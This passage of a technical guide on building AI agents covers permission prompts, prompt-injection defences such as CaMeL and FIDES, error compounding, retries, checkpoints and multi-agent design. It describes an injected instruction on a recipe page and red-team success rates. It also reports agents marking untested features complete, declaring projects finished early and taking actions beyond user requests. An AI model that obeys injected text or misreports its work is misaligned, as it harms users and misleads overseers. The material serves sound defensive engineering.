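Human approval of an agent's actions works only if people read the requests. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers they could neither inspect nor control much. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

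Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they seem to examine some requests more closely than others.

Anthropic also tested people in a coding study by replacing one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

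Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The testers might also have been more careful on their own projects, and boredom with a paid test could explain some of the decline. Even so, a 5% detection rate is far too low for approval to be the main safeguard in a long session.

Asking people for permission less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who worked outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

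Participants who had to approve every action accepted 40% of these seven excessive actions. A second group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. Setting rules reduced the number of prompts they saw, but they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, their assistant carried out about 60% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the first group.

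The experiment doesn't establish why. The groups weren't fully randomized, because Yan assigned some of the later participants only to the group with rules. Writing a rule may also have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Either way, only "allow" and "never" rules settle the decision in advance, since an "ask" rule leaves it for later.

The content of the prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and uninformative prompts in 31. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, shows the program's name but not what it will do to the user's files.

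Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend showing users whether an action is reversible. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may be tired of the prompts.

Sometimes the command alone doesn't contain enough information to judge the risk. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the risk may depend on what the agent has already done. Three £9 grocery orders could all pass a £10 limit per order, although together they cost £27. A useful approval prompt from the meal assistant would show the day's total spending, the delivery date, any allergens and the deadline for cancelling. It could also ask the user to approve a week's menu and budget at once, so that they have fewer decisions to make.

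### Why prompt injection works

Approval and permissions become more important when someone is trying to misuse the agent. Suppose the meal assistant finds a recipe on a web page that includes a sentence telling AI assistants to add a gift card to the order. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction rather than as part of the page, the result is a prompt injection.

This is possible because tool results enter the same prompt as instructions, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Markers show where each part of the prompt came from, and training teaches models to give more weight to text from the developer and the user. But the model processes the whole prompt in the same way, so this design doesn't guarantee that it will treat a tool result only as data.

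The agent needs the contents of web pages to do its job, so it can't avoid the problem by ignoring them. The text must influence which groceries the agent orders, but not whether it buys a gift card.

Tools also let an agent act on a misunderstanding. A chatbot that follows an injected instruction may give a bad answer, but an agent that follows one can spend money, delete files or send private information to a stranger.

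Developers can train models to resist injections or scan incoming text for suspicious instructions. Both methods reduce the risk but don't guarantee protection, because the model or filter may miss an attack. Architectural defences are designed on the assumption that an injection will sometimes fool the model, and they limit what can happen when one does.

### Separating untrusted text from decisions

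Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to apply this principle, each of which makes the agent less flexible.

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
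| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never receives the results | Reacting to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text | Changing the plan |
| Map-reduce | Separate model calls each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Details that don't fit the answer |
| Dual LLM | One model uses the tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Direct access to the text when choosing actions |
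| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and sends untrusted text to models without tools | Handling situations the program didn't anticipate |
| Context minimization | The harness removes the user's prompt before the model writes its final answer | Referring back to the exact request |

A fixed plan wouldn't fully protect the meal assistant. If the plan is to find a recipe, order the ingredients and email the menu, a malicious page can't add a fourth step, but it could still change the ingredients or the text of the email.

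CaMeL is the best-known system of the "code, then execute" type. A planning model turns the user's request into a program without reading any untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from documents and web pages. The harness runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted instructions. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL protects agents there much better than filtering the available tools or adding warnings to the prompt, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. It is also significantly slower than simpler defences (*ToolFence*, 2026), partly because the planning model has to write a whole program.

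How much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness depends heavily on the model. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested several models with CaMeL and other system-level defences. Attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time, but the agents completed between 26% and 67% of ordinary tasks when not under attack. A builder should therefore measure both rates before choosing a defence.

### Tracking where data came from

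FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as private or public. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. Ordinary code checks the labels before each important action.

A simple rule might forbid the meal assistant from placing an order whenever its context contains untrusted text. This would block the gift card order, but it would also stop the assistant from ordering ingredients after reading a recipe on the web.

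FIDES avoids some of these refusals by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context. It stores the recipe in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. If the main model needs information from the recipe, a second model, which has no tools, extracts it in a fixed format. For the meal assistant, that format could be a list of products from the shop's catalogue, which can't contain a sentence of instructions.

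With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With them, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, because it ran into fewer refusals. With the rules switched off, the extra machinery lowered task completion by 6.3%, and some attacks succeeded. The protection therefore depends on someone writing correct rules for each tool.

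Labels don't make the data accurate. A malicious recipe could still list an expensive ingredient, and the shop's catalogue would accept it. Some requests are also hard to handle because they require the agent to take instructions from data. If a user asks an assistant to complete everything on a shared to-do list, the text of the list has to determine what the assistant does.

### Limiting combinations of powers

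A builder can also apply the principle without a special planner, by separating abilities that are dangerous in combination. An agent that can read untrusted text, access private data and send messages could leak the data if a prompt injection succeeds. Removing any one of these abilities would block that route.

The meal assistant could search the web in a separate session that has no access to the user's address, allergies or payment details. Code would check that the session returned only products in the shop's catalogue and pass them to the session that places orders. This would be somewhat less convenient for the user, because the search couldn't account for their allergies and the ordering session would have to check for nuts afterwards.

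### Where the problem stands

Recent models resist injections much better than earlier ones. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each in July 2026. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without additional safeguards. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer and 19.03% of the time with full access.

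The attackers had optimized their attacks against an older Claude model, so the test doesn't show how the new models would handle attacks optimized against them. Repeating a scenario also adds less information than trying a new one. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample, about 4% of similar scenarios could still work despite zero successes in the test. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, so the reviewer's results could now be different.

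Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues went further. They thought it unlikely that general-purpose agents could offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depended on current kinds of language model. The newer test results show far fewer successful attacks, but they don't provide such a guarantee. The shop's £10 daily limit on the meal assistant would still hold if an attack succeeded.

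## Errors over long tasks: compounding, retrying and checking

Even without an attacker, any call to the model can produce a mistake, and a long task needs many calls. Sypherd and Belle warn that this makes failure almost inevitable over a long sequence, so they recommend that builders treat every call as a possible point of failure.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake makes the task fail. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is *p* to the power *n*. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right therefore completes a 20-step task with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

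Suppose the harness detects 80% of failed steps and retries each of those once. Out of 1,000 steps, 950 succeed the first time and 50 fail. The harness detects 40 of the failures, and 38 of the 40 retries succeed, because a retry also works 95% of the time. This raises the success rate to 98.8% per step and to 0.988²⁰, or about 79%, for the whole 20-step task.

Changing the numbers shows which part of this matters most.

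| What the harness does | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 95.0% | 36% |
| Detects 80% of failures, retries once | 98.8% | 79% |
| Detects 80% of failures, retries without limit | 99.0% | 81% |
| Detects 95% of failures, retries once | 99.5% | 91% |
| Detects 80% of failures, but only half the retries work | 97.0% | 54% |

Better detection adds much more than unlimited retries, which add very little because they can't fix a failure that the harness never detects. The last row is often the realistic one, since a step that failed because it was hard will probably be hard the second time too.

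*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to a given level *s*. The number of steps is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). For a 50% chance of success, this gives about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

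The formula assumes that any mistake ruins the whole task, which is too pessimistic for most agents. When the shop refused to sell the meal assistant a single lime, the failed order did no harm and the reply showed how to correct it. But if the assistant forgets a nut allergy, every later step can succeed and the dinner will still be dangerous. A builder therefore learns more from counting the steps where a mistake could go unnoticed or do lasting damage than from counting all the steps.

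In another respect, the formula is too optimistic, because it assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the accuracy of the next.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

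A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect first turn, so the error rate must have risen during the run. The longer context or the model's own earlier mistakes, which stay in the history, could explain the rise.

To separate the two causes, the researchers changed the model's earlier answers in the history. When they made all of them correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length did have an effect. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and it fell more as they inserted more, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that models learn in training to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so they tend to follow errors with more errors. Very large models handled a long, correct history well, but errors in the history still made them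 less accurate.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. They were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after right ones. Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, while DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six without writing out its reasoning.

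It is less certain that reasoning protects an agent doing ordinary work, because the reasoning models in this experiment didn't refer back to their earlier answers, as an agent often has to do mid-task. The researchers also read other people's notes on failed runs in three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. These judgements were subjective, but they fit the later finding by Xia and colleagues that search agents that had made more failed searches were more likely to give up.

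### Failure rates over hours of work

Most tasks don't divide into equal steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the time horizon isn't how long the agent itself works.

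*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. This is the step calculation with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes a task half the time would complete one twice as long only a quarter of the time. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter.

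Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after a re-analysis of METR's data allowed the rate to change over time. In the new model, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 0.5 to the power (*t*/*T*)*ᵏ*, where *T* is the 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a 50% horizon of ten hours, these values imply the following.

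| Task length | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Agents do better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts and worse on short ones, which matters to anyone who needs high reliability. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, the longest task it can complete 99% of the time is about nine minutes if the failure rate is constant and about half a minute if *k* is 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than this one and gives a 99% horizon roughly 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows the true figure.

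The rate can fall even if agents don't recover from their mistakes. If some tasks are easier than others for their length, agents fail the hard ones early and the easy ones remain. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* likewise suggests treating a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating, rather than as a chain of short subtasks. To the extent that this is right, plain retries help only with the tasks that have mixed results.

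The length of tasks that AI models can complete has grown quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The models did worse at tasks that depend on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

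The trend in time horizons is more certain than the length of any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

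The horizons also do not carry over directly to everyday work. METR's established tasks are self-contained and have results that a program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

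### Three ways to retry

Sypherd and Belle explain retries with the example of a user who writes "Order me an onion." The model writes code to call the ordering tool, and the tool returns an error, say, because the delivery date is missing. The harness can respond in three ways.

| Retry | What the model receives | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Static | The same prompt again, with a different seed | A chance slip in a short output that code can check, such as a missing bracket |
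| Informed | The request, the failed code, the error message and an instruction to try again | An error message that explains what went wrong |
| External | A fresh context with a new role, such as "expert debugger", plus the tool's definition, the request, the failed code and the error | A model that keeps making the same mistake |

A static retry might produce the missing date by luck, but nothing in the prompt tells the model that the first attempt lacked one. The harness has to change the seed, or the retry could repeat the failure exactly, and it may also need to raise the temperature if that is very low. The method works best when the output is easy to check. If the output is a paragraph of instructions for a later step, judging whether the second version is better can take more work than writing it.

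The informed retry is the natural choice for the onion because the error shows which field is missing, and the rest of the conversation is still in the context, including the user's remark that they will be home on Monday. The agent loop does much the same thing whenever it returns a tool's error to the model.

Its drawback is that failed attempts stay in the model's context, so after six of them the model has six examples of how to get the call wrong. An external retry starts a new context without most of them. Sinha and colleagues found that dropping older turns made models without reasoning more accurate for longer, although their task required little more than the latest total. An agent usually needs more of its history. If the harness doesn't copy the remark about Monday into the new context, the debugger can write a valid order for the wrong day, such as Thursday.

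None of this makes it safe to repeat an order that may already have gone through, which needs the same request key each time.

All three methods require someone or something to detect the mistake, and usually to know where it is. Sypherd and Belle cite research in which models struggled to locate errors but corrected them well once they had the location. This may be partly because mistakes often surface long after they happen. Suppose the meal assistant searches for recipes for two people instead of six, and nobody notices until the groceries arrive and the user complains that there isn't enough rice. The mistake can be corrected by changing one number, but locating it requires rereading every step, all of which look reasonable, and comparing them with a request that may be far back in the history.

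That research is from 2024 or earlier, and current models are probably better at it. The harness should still pass on to the model whatever identifies the source of the problem, such as a program's full error report. Finding the problem is the harder half of the repair, and a message such as "delivery_date is missing" does that for the model.

### Checking against facts, a second model or the agent's own opinion

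The most dependable checks compare the work with something outside the model. A coding agent can run tests, and the meal assistant can get the order from the shop and compare it with the shopping list. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the agent's final message is. But a check covers only what somebody thought to include. An order can match a shopping list that is wrong, and Liu and colleagues found that an agent that writes a faulty test can spend the rest of its run trying to pass it.

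Self-review needs the fewest resources of the alternatives, but it is also the weakest. In a 2026 post about agents that build whole applications, Anthropic reports that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person would find it obviously mediocre. The problem is worst in matters of taste, such as web page design, where their judgment can't be checked with a test.

Review can fail even when there is one right answer. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running total before each new addition. Gemma 3 models, which wrote out their reasoning, improved in the early turns, but the rechecking used so many tokens that they ran out of context sooner and then did worse. Qwen3 models with reasoning hardly improved, and some made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

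A second model, with its own context and instructions, falls between the two. Anthropic had one agent build an application and another evaluate it. Before each stage, the agents agreed in writing on what would count as finished. One stage, for a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the application in a browser as a user would. If any score fell below a set minimum, the builder had to fix the faults the evaluator had found.

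The evaluator was a poor tester at first. It found real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work, and it rarely tried anything unusual. The engineer read its logs for judgements they disagreed with and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. They still found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

The engineer gave the same one-sentence request for a retro game maker to a single agent and to the full system, which also had an agent for planning. The single agent's version looked fine, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The full system's version worked, with minor flaws, and cost more than 20 times as much. This was one request, judged by the person who built the system, so it shows what an evaluator can catch but is weak evidence of how often it does.

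The evaluator is worth its cost only when the task is near the limit of what the model can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer found that some tasks no longer needed the evaluator, though harder parts still benefited from it. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found a record button that switched on and off without recording anything.

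A builder can combine the methods according to how serious a mistake would be. For the meal assistant, ordinary code should check the allergens and the total price, since both have definite answers. A second model could judge whether seven dinners are varied enough. Having the agent review its own menu adds little to either check.

### Saving work so that a run can resume

A task that takes hours will sometimes stop for reasons unrelated to the model's accuracy, such as a computer restart, a service outage or a full context window. If the only record of the work is in the context, the agent has to start over.

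A checkpoint is a saved state from which the work can continue, and it also limits how much work must be redone after a mistake. Suppose an agent attempts the same 20-step task with 95% accuracy on each step, and a reliable test shows at the end whether the result is right. An agent that starts over after each failed attempt needs about 56 steps on average to succeed once. If it instead tests and saves its work after every five steps, and returns to the last checkpoint when a test fails, the average falls to about 26. Without a good test the advantage disappears, because the checkpoint can preserve the mistake along with the work.

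For the meal assistant, the saved state could be a short file:

```
{"goal": "dinners for Monday to Wednesday, no nuts",
 "monday":    {"recipe": "rice bowl", "order": "confirmed"},
 "tuesday":   {"recipe": "bean chilli", "order": "sent",
               "request_key": "order-c20b4e"},
 "wednesday": {"recipe": null},
 "next": "confirm Tuesday's order"}
```

The harness should write the request key to this file before it contacts the shop. If the computer then fails, the file shows an order that may have arrived, and the restarted harness can safely send it again with the same key. If the harness saved the order only after receiving a reply, a failure before that point would leave no record of the order in the file.

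According to *Long-running Agents*, a developer can build a working version of such a system in an evening with a short script and a JSON file, and most of what Google and Anthropic have added in their products makes the same pattern recoverable, secure and easier to monitor.

Coding agents can use version control, which programmers already use to save successive versions of their files. Each saved version, or commit, is a checkpoint with a short description of what changed. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) builds on this and compares an agent working across several context windows to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

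Anthropic's solution was to have the first session prepare for the others. According to *TL;DR*, a summary of the post, the first agent creates a script that sets up the development environment, a progress file that serves as a work log, and an initial commit. It also turns the specification into a list of features. Later sessions work on one feature at a time and leave notes for the next session.

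This arrangement responds to failures described in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*. Some agents attempted too much at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code with no explanation. Others saw that a lot of work already existed and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without trying them out. A list of features helps prevent agents from declaring the project finished too early, because unfinished items remain visible. It doesn't prevent them from marking untested features as complete unless something other than the agent's opinion decides when an item is complete.

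Version control restores only files. If the meal assistant returns to a checkpoint from before it emailed the guests, the guests still have the email. The saved state has to record any actions already taken outside the computer, so that the resumed agent doesn't assume they never happened.

### Agents that get stuck or stop early

A stuck agent keeps working without getting closer to the goal. The simplest way to detect one is to compare recent tool calls. If the agent has made the same call with the same arguments and received the same result three times in a row, a fourth attempt is unlikely to help. The harness can then add a message about the repetition to the model's context, start a fresh context, or pause for user input.

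The comparison has to include the result of each call. An agent that checks every minute whether a delivery has left the shop has a good reason to make identical calls, and the builder may need to exempt tools like that. Exact comparison also misses an agent that rewords its request each time, as the shopping agent did. A measure of progress catches both kinds of repetition. If the meal assistant has made 15 tool calls since it last settled a dinner, the harness can step in even if no two calls were the same. The right limit depends on the task, and a low one will interrupt some agents just before they succeed.

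Agents can also stop too early. Anthropic found that some models began to wrap up their work as they neared their own estimate of the context window's limit, a behavior it calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the same agent continued in a shortened version of the conversation. A context reset fixed it by ending the session and starting a new agent with an empty context and a written handover, which gave the state of the work and the next steps. Resets take extra time and tokens, and the new agent has no information about earlier work beyond what the handover includes.

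A restart loop, such as the Ralph loop described earlier, automates this by starting a new session whenever the agent stops before the work is done. It needs a reliable test of completion and a limit on attempts. For the meal assistant, the loop could run until the shop has confirmed an order for each dinner, or stop and hand the problem to the user after three sessions without a new confirmation.

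A harness may need such machinery for one model but not for the next. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped ending its work early, so Anthropic removed the resets and relied on compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this case to warn that a harness's assumptions about what a model can't do go out of date. With Opus 4.6, the engineer who built the application harness first cut it back radically, got worse results, and couldn't tell which missing part was responsible. The engineer then removed one part at a time and found that the division into stages was unnecessary, since the builder ran coherently for more than two hours without it.

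## One agent or several

Anthropic's application-building system used one agent to plan, another to write the code and a third to evaluate the result. The standard diagram shows only one agent, so it doesn't help a builder decide whether to divide the work or what each agent should receive from the others.

### Three ways to divide the work

The simplest option is to keep one model and one context and change only the instructions. The meal assistant could propose seven dinners as a cook and then check them as a dietitian, with the same history in its context both times.

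A sub-agent is a separate agent with a fresh context. Willison (2025) describes it as solving a single problem and returning the answer to its parent. The orchestrator-workers workflow can use sub-agents as its workers, and a main agent combines their answers.

Independent agents each have their own context and often their own owner. They have no parent agent and cooperate only by exchanging messages. For example, a user's meal assistant might arrange a delivery with a shop's agent.

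| | What the parts share | What passes between them | Who combines the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, several roles | The whole context | Nothing, since each role receives the same history | The same model |
| Sub-agents | Sometimes files, but usually not the conversation | An instruction one way and a summary the other | The main agent |
| Independent agents | Only what their owners choose to expose | Messages in both directions | One chosen agent, a vote, or nobody |

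The coding harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined range from Aider, which has no sub-agents by design, to Claude Code, which supports recursive ones. Omnigent, from the software company Databricks, coordinates eleven other suppliers' harnesses. Few developers seem to configure sub-agents themselves. Rombaut cites a 2026 study of 2,926 GitHub repositories in which such settings were rare.

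### Personas

A persona is an instruction that tells the model who it is, such as "You are a senior software engineer." Builders have used personas since AutoGPT. The "expert debugger" in Sypherd and Belle's external retry has a persona too, but it also starts with a fresh context, so a successful retry doesn't show that the persona helped.

Newer advice is less favourable to such phrases. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, rejects them and concentrates on giving the model the right information. Cognition bases this judgement on experience, and ZenML doesn't report any test of it.

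The closest experiment tested whole system prompts. Lin and colleagues, cited by Barbaste and colleagues, used software to improve a coding harness and then tested the changed components separately. The tools, the long-term memory and the code between the model and its tools accounted for the improvement, while the system prompt alone did not. A persona is usually one sentence of the system prompt, so this is only an indirect reason to expect little from it.

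Some people still favor specialized agents. Osmani writes in *The Code Agent Orchestra* that an agent responsible only for the data layer produces significantly better database code than a generalist, but gives no measurements. Such an agent would also have a shorter context and a narrower task, and either could explain the difference.

A builder can easily test a persona by running the same tasks with and without the persona sentence, changing nothing else. Until a test shows a gain, a specific instruction is probably a better use of the space. For example, "Check every dinner for nuts" states a task that the model would have to infer from "You are a leading dietitian."

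### One delegation from instruction to summary

Suppose a user is planning a week of dinners for two. Early in the conversation, they mention a nut allergy and a broken oven. Thirty messages later only Thursday is left, and the main agent delegates it with a tool call:

```
{"name": "start_subagent",
 "arguments": {
   "objective": "Find a dinner for two for Thursday. No nuts.
      Use up the rice, beans and tomatoes.",
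   "guidance": "Search the recipe book, not the web.",
   "limits": "Do not plan other days.",
   "tools": ["search_recipes"],
   "return": "Name, cooking time, missing ingredients"}}
```

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) recommends giving each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

The harness starts a second agent loop. Its context contains standing instructions, the definition of `search_recipes` and the text of the request, but none of the conversation. The sub-agent can't buy anything, because it has no ordering tool.

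It runs six searches, which return 24,000 tokens of recipes, and finishes with one line: "Stuffed tomatoes with rice and beans. 45 minutes. Missing: 1 onion." The harness adds that line to the main agent's context as the result of the tool call, and the main agent then orders an onion.

On Thursday, the user discovers that the tomatoes need an oven. The main agent had not told the sub-agent that the user couldn't use one, so the sub-agent could not rule out the recipe. The main agent couldn't catch the problem either, because the format it had requested had no place for the cooking method.

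Adding "no oven" to the instruction would have prevented this. Asking for the reply to list the equipment would also have helped, and it would still work when the main agent forgets to pass something on. Sending the whole conversation is safer than either, but the sub-agent no longer starts with a short context.

Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that sub-agents are useful mainly because they keep material out of the main agent's context, and that speed matters less. Garg calls the argument exploratory and bases it on one incident, in which the main agent received one line instead of 24,000 tokens.

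The oven is an example of a "data gap", one of four kinds of handover failure that *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) takes from earlier research. The other three could also occur in the meal assistant. With referential drift, two agents might understand "the second recipe" as different dishes. With signal corruption, four limes might become forty in a summary. With a capability gap, the main agent might ask a sub-agent without an ordering tool to place an order.

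### Two posts from June 2025

Cognition and Anthropic published apparently opposite advice on consecutive days in June 2025. Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan wrote the company's post, *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, and explained its reasoning again in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025).

In Yan's example, two sub-agents build a clone of Flappy Bird. One makes a background that resembles Super Mario, and the other makes a bird from a different game. Each has followed its instructions, but the parts don't match. Yan's first principle is therefore to give each agent the full context, including everything the other agents have done, and not only a message about it.

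That doesn't help agents that work at the same time, since none can read decisions the others haven't made yet. Seven sub-agents planning one dinner each, for example, could all decide to use up the same bag of rice. Every action also involves small, unstated choices of style or method, which parallel agents may make differently. Yan recommended having one agent do the job in sequence, with a summary of the history if it grew too long. He accepted sub-agents that only read, though even these could return contradictory findings.

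Anthropic's post described a system for web research. A lead agent plans the work and saves its plan outside the context. It then starts three to five sub-agents at once, reads their findings and decides whether to start more. A separate agent adds the citations at the end. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched one company after another and failed, while the multi-agent system divided the list among its sub-agents.

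The first versions delegated badly. Some started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis and two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic added rules to the prompt: one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

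The team also cost far more to run, because a multi-agent system typically used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about four times). On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% therefore combines the effect of dividing the work with the effect of using more tokens.

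Dividing a job among agents doesn't have to use more tokens. In the earlier example of a 50-step task, one agent sent 2.7 million input tokens. Five sub-agents taking ten steps each would send 140,000 tokens apiece, or 700,000 in total, plus whatever the lead agent sent. But if each sub-agent also had to send 40,000 tokens of shared history at every step, as Yan's first principle might require, the sub-agents' total would return to 2.7 million. Caching would reduce the cost in every case, and real teams of agents tend to take extra steps, so these figures only illustrate how sharing context can cancel the saving.

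The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic also wrote that most coding tasks have fewer independent parts than research does, and that teams of agents are poorly suited to tasks where every agent needs the same context.

### The same budget for one agent and for a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and total computation to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and design, with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

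The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and the software joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, a coordinator assigned work and checked the results. Decentralized agents debated in rounds, and hybrid teams had a coordinator and some direct messages between agents. The table shows average success for three of the five designs.

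| Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Software problems | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

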